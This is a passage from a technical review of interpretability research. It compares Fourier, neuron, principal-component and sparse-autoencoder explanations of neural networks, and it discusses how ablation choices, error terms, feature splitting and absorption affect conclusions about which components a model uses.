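| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

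Every change had the same kind of effect on both tasks, so the tests are weak evidence for cosets. They are also weaker evidence against representations than Stander and colleagues believed, since replacing ReLU with the absolute value also helps networks that add using Fourier waves. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2. The x/2 parts cancel when the network sums its neurons' outputs, so switching to |x| doubles the useful signal.

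Wu and colleagues then showed that both teams had described the neurons correctly. In the 4 × 4 representation, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, and each neuron's weights come from a pair of these vectors. Such a neuron follows a single irreducible representation when described in Fourier terms and is constant on cosets when described element by element. They proved that a function has both properties if and only if it comes from such a set of vectors. The earlier accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons combine.

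To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy without running every input. Across 100 networks trained to reorder five items, the coset explanation guaranteed 0 per cent every time. Their own explanation guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average, with nearly 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for the rest. They could not get a useful guarantee from the representation account, because it does not explain how ReLU multiplies the matrices. A guarantee of 0 does not refute an explanation, since the program uses the worst case for everything left unexplained. But the comparison revealed gaps that the ablations had missed, including gaps in Wu and colleagues' own account of about half the networks.

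### How language models add

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, and researchers have offered three main accounts of how they do it.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it then did with 99.7 per cent accuracy. They applied the Fourier transform to the model's scores for the possible answers instead of to the inputs. A low-frequency wave raises the scores of all numbers near the answer, while a wave with period 2 raises those of all even or all odd numbers. Because the scores depend linearly on the activation, filtering out a band of frequencies is a projection in activation space, so it can be done on a single run. The table gives the model's accuracy after they filtered the outputs of every attention block, every MLP, or both.

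| Blocks filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the MLPs' low frequencies, the model usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without attention's high frequencies, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the answer's size and attention mainly determines its last digit.

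The roles of attention and the MLPs are less distinct than the single removals suggest. Removing the high frequencies from the MLPs alone lowers performance by 1.6 points, and from attention alone by 21.4, but removing them from both lowers it by 72.7. The MLPs' high frequencies therefore matter a great deal once attention's are gone.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that numbers lie on a helix in the residual stream of several models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The helix combines a straight line for a number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Several circles are useful because numbers that are close together on one can be far apart on another. For example, in a similar system described in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, 16, 17 and 18 nearly coincide on the circle of period 100, but the even-odd feature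 separates 17 from 16 and 18.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and that later layers read the answer from it. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b fitted the activations better than 27 principal components. In a post about the work, they report that removing the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation vector. But the helix did worse than principal components on some other numerical tasks, so the models probably store more about numbers than the helix describes.

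Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used neurons as their units in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Llama and Pythia models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They first found the important heads and MLPs by replacing a whole component's activity with its value on another prompt. In Llama3-8B, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when everything else was mean-ablated.

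Nikankin and colleagues then ranked individual neurons in the same way and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness in the middle and late layers. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. For example, one was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the top neurons to at least one such rule. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and regard Fourier features as only part of it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that removing such neurons severely damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact.

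Much of this evidence is consistent. A neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 contributes mostly low-frequency waves to the scores, and one that favours even results contributes a wave of period 2. Together, such neurons would produce both of the frequency bands that Zhou and colleagues filtered. The helix ablation is also compatible with the neuron account, because the heuristic neurons could be reading a and b from the helix.

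The accounts disagree about whether a single rule covers all sums. If the MLPs rotate one helix by the other, the same operation should work for every pair of numbers. But if they use separate heuristics, removing one group of neurons should impair only the sums that group's rule covers. Either mechanism could produce the overall recovery figures, so those figures can't show which one the MLPs use.

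*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies how Llama calculates with months and weekdays, which the model represents on circles. Llama solves these problems with ordinary base-10 addition, so you can't tell from the shape of a representation which arithmetic the model performs on it. The paper also identifies the neurons responsible for the calculation, and in this case the circles and the neurons are two descriptions of the same mechanism. Two of these neurons have output weights that point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.997), but they push the result in opposite directions because one always has a negative activation.

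### Did the choice of basis guarantee the result?

For modular addition, there is some truth in the objection that researchers chose Fourier components because they already suspected a rotation algorithm, and so were bound to find one. The correct answer depends only on a + b − c, and any function of that quantity is a sum of waves in it. So removing all of those waves would ruin any network that solves the task, including one that had only memorised a table of answers.

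But such a table would not give Nanda and colleagues' results. Suppose that it scores the correct answer 1 and every other answer 0. As a sum of waves, this is

score = (1/113) × [1 + 2 × the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over all 56 frequencies].

In the table, all the frequencies have equal weight. Removing any five lowers the correct answer's score to 0.91 and raises no other above 0.09, so the table still gets every sum right. In the trained network, removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to guessing, while removing the other 51 did no harm. The choice of basis guaranteed neither outcome. The researchers read the key frequencies off the weights rather than choosing them in advance, and got a different set for each network. The project also drew on observation from early on, when co-author Tom Lieberum noticed unexpected periodic patterns inside a trained network.

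The objection is harder to answer for language models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds strong Fourier components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of several kinds of model. In one of them, an older recurrent design, a simple classifier could not reliably recover a number's remainder after division by these periods, because the embeddings varied too much in other ways. A strong Fourier component therefore does not prove that a model can use the remainder.

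Fourier axes can also miss most of a computation. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) studied addition and subtraction in a model that reads both text and images. Swapping activity along Fourier-aligned directions recovered only 23 per cent of the causal effect. Swapping activity within learned 22-dimensional subspaces produced the intended answer 69 to 86 per cent of the time. The researchers trained those subspaces to control the answer, so a high score was expected. The low Fourier score still counts against treating Fourier directions as the model's main axes for arithmetic.

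## Are principal components or random directions better axes than neurons?

Fourier axes are available only when the task has a known mathematical structure. In most layers, an experimenter who doubts that neurons are the right axes has to find others in the recorded activations, and principal components are a common choice. Random directions serve as a control. If neurons are special, inspecting or ablating them should give different results from doing the same to random directions in the same layer.

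### Variance is not importance

For recorded activations x with average m, the variance along a unit vector u is the average of (u·(x − m))². If a linear readout has weights w, mean-ablating the direction u gives a squared error of

(w·u)² × variance along u.

Principal component analysis ranks directions only by the second factor, so it can put them in the wrong order. The table describes a layer with two uncorrelated coordinates, which are already its principal components.

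| Coordinate | Standard deviation | Variance | Readout weight | Squared error when mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The first coordinate has 100 times the variance of the second but 1/100 of the effect on the output. Keeping only the first would retain 99 per cent of the activation's variance but lose 99 per cent of the output's variance.

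A neuron's variance also depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. If the second coordinate is a ReLU neuron, rescaling it this way makes the standard deviations 10 and 100 and both readout weights 0.1. The ablation errors are still 1 and 100, but the ranking by variance has reversed. The rescaling also changes the directions of principal components that mix several neurons.

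*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that principal components are the best directions for preserving a network's predictions if the later layers preserve all distances and the network gives the correct label with certainty on every validation example. The paper calls these assumptions extremely stringent. Trained networks can depart far from them. In the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained to combine reorderings, the directions that mattered held only 11 per cent of the variance. In a language model's residual stream, a few outlier coordinates can dominate the first components.

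### Do random directions look as meaningful as units?

Most of the early tests used convolutional networks that classify images. Each unit applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so its activation is a map instead of a single number. Units are the counterpart of neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each map separately.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated individual units and random directions in the same layer, then looked for what each set of images had in common. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units are no better than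 random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest responses.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this visual judgement with a score. They assembled images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts, from colours to kinds of scene. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared this area with the area labelled, say, "lamp". The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold.

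They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer still held all the information, because later layers could undo the rotation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed this by retraining the top layers of a scene classifier. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent on the rotated layer and 51.9 per cent on the original.

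Their longer study also helps explain the 2013 result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction scored lower than the best unit over the whole dataset. A handful of top images can therefore make a direction look more selective than it is.

These experiments are good evidence that units in such networks match nameable concepts better than random directions do. The match depends partly on training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their statistics over a batch of images, significantly reduced the number of detectors. The researchers suspect this is because it lets the network rotate its axes more easily. The score measures only whether a unit's activity coincides with a label, so an experimenter has to ablate the unit to find out whether the network uses it.

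### Ablating selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is its average activation on its favourite class and μ₂ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then ablated units one at a time and measured the increase in loss on test images.

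Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers about how a network works.

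They used zero as the replacement value, after finding that it did significantly less damage than the mean as they ablated increasing numbers of units in the CIFAR-10 networks. This is the opposite of what happens with a linear readout. A likely reason is that ReLU units are silent on many inputs, so replacing their outputs with the mean sends later layers weak signals where they would normally receive none. The five-neuron network for addition modulo 5 behaved the same way.

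Despite the paper's title, its ablations removed only units. To test other directions, the researchers added random noise to all the units at once. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels were more sensitive to both the ablations and the noise than normally trained networks were, so this difference does not seem to depend on the unit axes. The noise experiment did not compare removing a unit with removing a random direction.

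Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, made that comparison and also measured accuracy for each class. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Zeroing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points, so it barely shows in an average over classes. For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, zeroing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

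Both conclusions about selectivity can therefore be right. Ablating the more selective units hurt overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but hurt the worst-affected class more. Changing only the output measure, with the same axes and replacement value, reversed the ranking.

To remove a random direction, the researchers rotated the layer's activations at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, a deeper image classifier, removing a unit generally hurt its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. Removing a unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was very small.

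This control is reasonably fair. Over a full set of perpendicular axes, the squared sizes of the removed parts add up to the squared length of the activation, so ablations in the two bases remove equal amounts on average. The largest drop among hundreds of classes will usually be above zero by chance, but this affects both bases. Zero is also a more natural value for a ReLU unit than for a mixture of units. This should make the random directions look more important, but ablating the units still did more damage.

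The advantage of units again depended on training. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, ablating any one unit of that layer did much less class-specific damage. The information was then spread over many units.

Redundancy of this kind limits what single ablations can establish. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this redundancy may explain why studies of selective units disagree. It adds that ablating a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Testing that requires changing how the network is trained. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the data, a role that ablating only the trained network would miss.

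### Principal components against neurons

Random directions are a weak alternative to neurons because they are chosen without regard to the network. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations before the nonlinear function. They use "completeness" to mean how fully an explanation reflects what a layer does, which differs from the completeness of a circuit.

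One of their two measures of completeness was the share of variance that the top axes explain. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 principal components explained 80 per cent of the variance. It took the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance to explain as much. The principal components could not have done worse than the neurons, because no other set of 42 perpendicular directions can explain more variance than the first 42 principal components. But the size of the gap shows that the neurons' activity is strongly correlated.

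Dey and colleagues also measured an ablation curve. They removed axes one after another, starting with the highest variance, and tracked accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed principal components than when they removed neurons. These layers' function therefore depends heavily on their high-variance directions. The two-coordinate example shows that this is not always the case.

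The curves are weaker evidence that principal components are the better units of explanation. They compare equal numbers of axes, so removing principal components takes away more of the activation at each step. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components account for as much variance as 2,782 neurons, and removing that many neurons might do just as much damage as removing the 42 components.

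In the interpretability test, 22 participants saw two rows of image patches for each axis. One row was ordered from low to high values along the axis, the other was shuffled, and participants had to pick the row that changed coherently. On average, they did better with principal components in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. The task tests whether people can see a gradual change, not whether they can say what the axis represents, and the change may be easier to see along an axis with a wide range of values.

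*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 481 participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The test compared neurons with dictionary features, counting an axis as interpretable if people could recognise a common pattern in its top images and find it again in new ones. Dictionary features did better in all three experiments, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 scored as more interpretable than VGG16 only when the researchers used dictionary features.

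Neurons did worse than the alternative axes in both studies, but the alternatives and tasks differed, so the results don't show whether principal components are better than dictionary features. The 2026 experiments also involved no ablation, and whether people can recognise a pattern along an axis doesn't establish whether later layers use it.

### Adding the gradients

Both factors in the ablation error matter, so a natural improvement is to choose axes using the variance of the activations and the sensitivity of the next layer together. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, built such a method, working backwards from the last layer:

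1. Record the layer's activations, subtract their average and find the principal components. Drop those with almost no variance and rescale the rest so that each has a variance of 1.
2. For every input, compute the Jacobian, a matrix of gradients that give the response of each feature in the next layer to a small change along each direction in this one.
3. Stack these matrices and find the right singular vectors of the result. These are perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly the next layer responds to them over the whole dataset.
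4. Use the singular vectors as the new axes, drop those with almost no effect and scale the others by the size of their effect.

In the two-coordinate example, step 1 divides the first coordinate by 10. In the rescaled coordinates z₁ and z₂, the output is z₁ + 10z₂, so the Jacobian is (1, 10) on every input. The leading singular vector points along (1, 10) and accounts for the entire output. The perpendicular direction, (10, −1), has no effect on the output, so the method drops it. Because of the rescaling in step 1, multiplying a neuron by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 no longer changes the result.

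This example is easy because a single linear output always has one direction that controls it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on five transformers trained to add modulo 113. Across the middle layers of all five networks, principal component analysis produced about 14 features with no apparent effect on the output, while the new method produced 3. But the new features were clearly purer in only one network. In the other four, about as many principal components as new features followed a single Fourier wave.

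They also ablated connections between features in neighbouring layers. They cut each connection by setting the sending feature to zero for one receiving feature only. Setting it to zero is mean ablation, because step 1 centres the activations. They counted how many connections a network needed to keep 99.9 per cent accuracy. Across the attention block, networks always needed fewer connections with the new axes than with principal components, but across the feed-forward block this was true in only three of the five networks.

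The results were better for small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. The new axes needed fewer connections in every layer of all five networks. In each layer, one axis accounted for nearly all of the separation between animals and vehicles, which principal components spread over several axes. Setting that axis to its average for the image's true category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This confirms that later layers use the axis to distinguish animals from vehicles, but it does not show that the network could have done better alone, because the change gives it part of the correct answer.

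The method gave little benefit on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four axes mostly tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning, much like the principal components. With either set of axes, the researchers could cut 80 to 95 per cent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new axes were only slightly and inconsistently better. In a much smaller language model, trained on simple stories, the new axes consistently required fewer connections across the attention and feed-forward blocks. The researchers had used more data to compute these axes, which may have helped. They judged that even a similar gain in GPT-2 would not make its computations understandable.

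Using one set of axes for all inputs may be part of the difficulty. For a single input, the singular vectors of the Jacobian give the sparsest possible connections, but Bushnaq and colleagues had no proof that this holds for the stacked matrix. They themselves attribute the difficulty to the method's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A language model may store many more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. If so, no basis can give every feature its own axis.

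## What changes when the components are learned?

Superposition is easiest to see in a plane that holds three features, whose directions have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading the activation along its direction gives 1. When only the second is active, with the same strength, the reading is −0.5. A ReLU turns this into 0, so a later neuron can detect the first feature without responding to the second alone. When both are active, the reading is 0.5, half the first feature's actual strength. The arrangement works only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

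No pair of perpendicular axes can separate these features. If an experimenter points one axis along the first feature and ablates that axis, the first feature disappears, but each of the others also loses a quarter of its squared length. To ablate the features one at a time, the experimenter needs three directions in a two-dimensional space and a rule for determining how strongly each is active.

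A sparse autoencoder learns both. Its encoder computes the strengths from the activation x:

f = ReLU(Ex + a),

where E is a matrix and a is a constant vector. Its decoder then adds up the weighted directions and the constant b, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, a, b and the directions to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

averaged over many recorded activations. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate. A common variant, TopK, simply keeps the k largest strengths.

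The number λ sets the balance between sparsity and accuracy. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues varied it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and found a smooth trade-off, with no bend in the curve to mark one setting as correct. They took this as some evidence that an activation space has no single correct sparse decomposition. An experimenter who uses a learned dictionary therefore still chooses the axes, through the training settings.

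### What "ablate a feature" leaves open

The most direct method is to subtract the feature's contribution from the activation, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does:

x′ = x − fᵢvᵢ.

Li and Subramani instead splice the autoencoder into the model, so that later layers receive the reconstruction plus the error term ε. Setting fᵢ to zero then gives the same x′. But if the experimenter passes on only the edited reconstruction, the result is x − fᵢvᵢ − ε, so the ablation removes the error term along with the feature. Mean ablation with the error term kept gives x − (fᵢ − f̄ᵢ)vᵢ, where f̄ᵢ is the feature's average strength.

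Suppose a feature is active on 5 of 100 tokens, always with strength 2, so its average over all 100 tokens is 0.1. Suppose also that each unit of the feature raises the output by 1, and that the error term adds 0.8 to the output at every token.

| Ablation | Drop in output where the feature is active | Drop where it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, error kept | 2 | 0 |
| Zero, error dropped | 2.8 | 0.8 |
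| Mean, error kept | 1.9 | −0.1 |

Mean ablation adds a little of the feature at 95 tokens where the model had none. These additions total 9.5, as do the removals at the other five tokens. Zero ablation avoids this because a sparse feature, like a ReLU neuron, is normally zero when inactive.

The experimenter also has to choose which token positions to ablate. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablates features only at the last token of the prompt. A feature that is active only at earlier tokens would appear to have no effect in such a test, even if attention heads carry its information forward.

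### Fewer patches than principal components

The first comparison with another basis used the task of completing "Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. Cunningham and colleagues worked on layer 11 of Pythia-410M and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on a target sentence in which another name replaces the correct one, and record every feature's strength at every token.
2. Run the original sentence up to the same layer.
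3. For a chosen set of features, add the difference between the two strengths times the feature's direction. The rest of the activation, including the error term, stays as it was.
4. Let the model finish, and measure how far its predictions are from those on the target sentence.

This experiment is a counterfactual ablation of a set of features. An automatic search chose the order in which to add features to the set, and the researchers repeated the procedure with principal components. Dictionary features brought the predictions equally close to the target with fewer patches and smaller changes to the activation than principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage seems to depend on sparsity as well as on the freedom to learn directions.

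The result suggested that dictionaries are promising units for ablation, but it came from one task, and principal components are a weak baseline because they are chosen only to capture variance. The sparser dictionaries also remained further from the target, even with many features patched, because they reconstruct the activation less accurately.

Later experiments have localised some behaviours to very few features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* studies tasks that a model has to work out from its prompt. On one task, zeroing nine selected features at the last token while keeping the error term cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Zeroing random sets of nine similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average. But the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 points across the tasks and types of autoencoder.

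Ablating selected features sometimes does no more damage than ablating random ones. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) ablated features from a learned dictionary in a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the highest-ranked features lowered performance by about 3 per cent, more than removing the directions from which a linear classifier could decode the task's variables, but no more than removing random sets of features. The network uses the activity that the dictionary describes, but the dictionary does not isolate the important part of that activity.

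### The part the dictionary leaves out

When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, without ablating any feature, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, an increase of 0.47 in the average loss per token. An experimenter who zeroes a feature, drops the error term and compares the result with the intact model would wrongly attribute this increase to the feature too. Comparing the result with the unedited reconstruction avoids that mistake, but the experimenter is then measuring the feature's effect in a model that already performs worse than the original.

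The error term is small but may still have a large effect, because variance is a poor guide to effect. A bigger dictionary may not solve the problem. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that much of the error can be predicted from the activation itself, which suggests that the error has structure the dictionary missed. It also found that a nonlinear part of the error stayed constant as the autoencoders grew, with sparsity held fixed.

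Marks and colleagues deal with this by treating error terms as components of the circuit alongside the features. An experimenter can then ablate an error term and measure its effect. A large effect means that part of the behaviour depends on information the dictionary doesn't capture, so the feature labels can't explain that part.

### One concept spread over several features

Larger dictionaries often divide a broad feature into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a simple model in which a parent feature with direction v becomes several children with the same direction, each active on a different group of inputs. With a linear readout, the average squared errors from zero-ablating each child separately add up to the error from zero-ablating the parent. If a parent splits into ten equally active children, each appears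 a tenth as important as the parent, even though the network has not changed. Projecting out the shared direction v would still remove all ten at once.

Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active only on apostrophes, though not on all of them. Ablating it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Two other features covered contexts such as "they'll" and "won't", so an experimenter who knew only the first feature would underestimate how much the model uses apostrophes.

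Feature absorption is a less obvious problem. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates it with India and Asia. Every text about India is also about Asia, so a dictionary with a separate feature for each would have to activate both on texts about India. Combining them reduces the sparsity penalty. If the penalty is λ per unit of strength, and the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both have strength 1, their combined penalty is 2λ. A single feature with a direction of length 1 halfway between them can produce the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to produce an "India" feature that includes Asia, and an "Asia" feature that doesn't activate on texts about India.

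When an "India" feature absorbs the role of an "Asia" feature, zeroing the "Asia" feature has no effect on texts about India, even if the model uses the fact that India is in Asia. Zeroing the "India" feature removes the information about both India and Asia, so the experimenter may attribute an effect of the Asia information to India. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains the standard measure of absorption using a feature for words that start with S. If that feature is active on 7 of 10 such words and other features cover the remaining 3, the absorption score is 30 per cent. Chanin and colleagues, who described absorption in 2024, used ablation to find the absorbing features. A later benchmark instead measures each feature's contribution to a linear classifier, which gives more consistent results across layers.

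*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that, among pairs of features with similar directions, 21.5 per cent were active at largely separate positions, as split features would be. In 15.3 per cent of pairs, one feature's positions lay largely within the other's, which is compatible with absorption. To test whether a model uses a concept, an experimenter therefore has to ablate all the features that carry it, and no general method guarantees finding them all.

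### Good scores from random networks

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily people or language models can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested these measures on networks that had learned nothing in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. They then measured how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated the features.

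For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained version did better. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. Random weights evidently preserve enough information about which token is present for a dictionary to recover it. But features in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in the trained network's later layers responded to a wider variety.

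In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but fixed either the dictionary's encoder or its feature directions at their random starting values, or let the directions move only slightly. On Gemma-2-2B, these dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of causal editing, which changes features to make a precise change in the model's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

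The second comparison matters for ablation because it shows that a successful intervention is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own units. However, the dictionaries with movable directions were only partly random, because each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8). That is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to the starting direction.

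Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all common ones, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that even when an autoencoder learns a correct direction, its encoder may fail to activate that direction when the true feature is present, in which case zeroing it does nothing.

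### Choosing features by activity or by effect

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually ablate only those whose activity correlates with the behaviour. But a feature can be active without affecting the model's answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two features that were active when a model was asked for the colour of grass and that both seemed to represent green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other did nothing. The second feature affected colour codes, and inhibiting it when the model was asked for the code for green changed the answer to the code for blue. These interventions pushed features below their normal values, which is stronger than ablation.

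*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why this can happen and measures how often it does. Suppose two features always have the same strength and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first feature predicts the output perfectly, but ablating it has no effect. No amount of data on normal activity can show which feature the output depends on, because the two never differ, but gradients can, because they treat each feature separately.

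Guo and colleagues tested the two approaches on four language models and eleven tasks, including facts, arithmetic and name completion. They selected candidate features with a statistical importance test that accounts for correlations between features. They then zeroed each feature separately at every token but the first, kept the error term, and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer. They compared two predictions of this change. One came from a probe, a linear regression on the feature's activity at the last token, and the other from multiplying the change in activation on each prompt by the gradient.

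In a separate test, they used each method to choose sets of up to ten features and zeroed them on new prompts. The last two columns give the average size of the effect, in standard deviations of the answer's log probability.

| Model | Sign correct, gradient | Sign correct, probe | Effect of set chosen by gradient | Effect of set chosen by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.467 | 0.013 |
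| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.511 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.165 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.310 | 0.001 |

The probe did worse than a coin toss because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It made this prediction whenever a feature was inactive at the last token, even if ablation removed the feature from earlier tokens. Averaging activity over all positions nearly eliminated this problem, but the sign predicted by the averaged probes still differed from the gradient's for 16 to 54 per cent of features.

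The probe made a different kind of mistake with mean ablation than with zero ablation. Mean ablation alters a feature even where it is inactive, so the probe almost always predicted some change. But the share of features for which the probe and the gradient predicted opposite effects was higher than with zero ablation, rising from 11 to 29 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and from 13 to 35 per cent in the small Llama sample. When Guo and colleagues ablated whole sets of features, the gradient predicted the result better than the probe in all four models, with both zero and mean ablation.

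Ablating sets chosen by gradient also had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation or a rank test in all 28 combinations of model and task. This is partly by design, since the gradient method chose sets to maximise the predicted effect of ablation. The gradient sets also had larger effects than sets chosen by the original importance test in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average advantage was too uncertain to show a difference between the two methods.

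Ablating a higher-ranked feature can affect the model's output less than ablating a lower-ranked one. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that the importance test ranked first changed this only to 0.353, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Yet zeroing the first-ranked feature changed the activation four times as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example from cases where the gradient-chosen set had the larger effect, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

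### Learning the components by ablating them

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, and researchers discover only afterwards what its features do when removed. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made ablation part of the training and applied it to the weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

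W = p₁q₁ᵀ + p₂q₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

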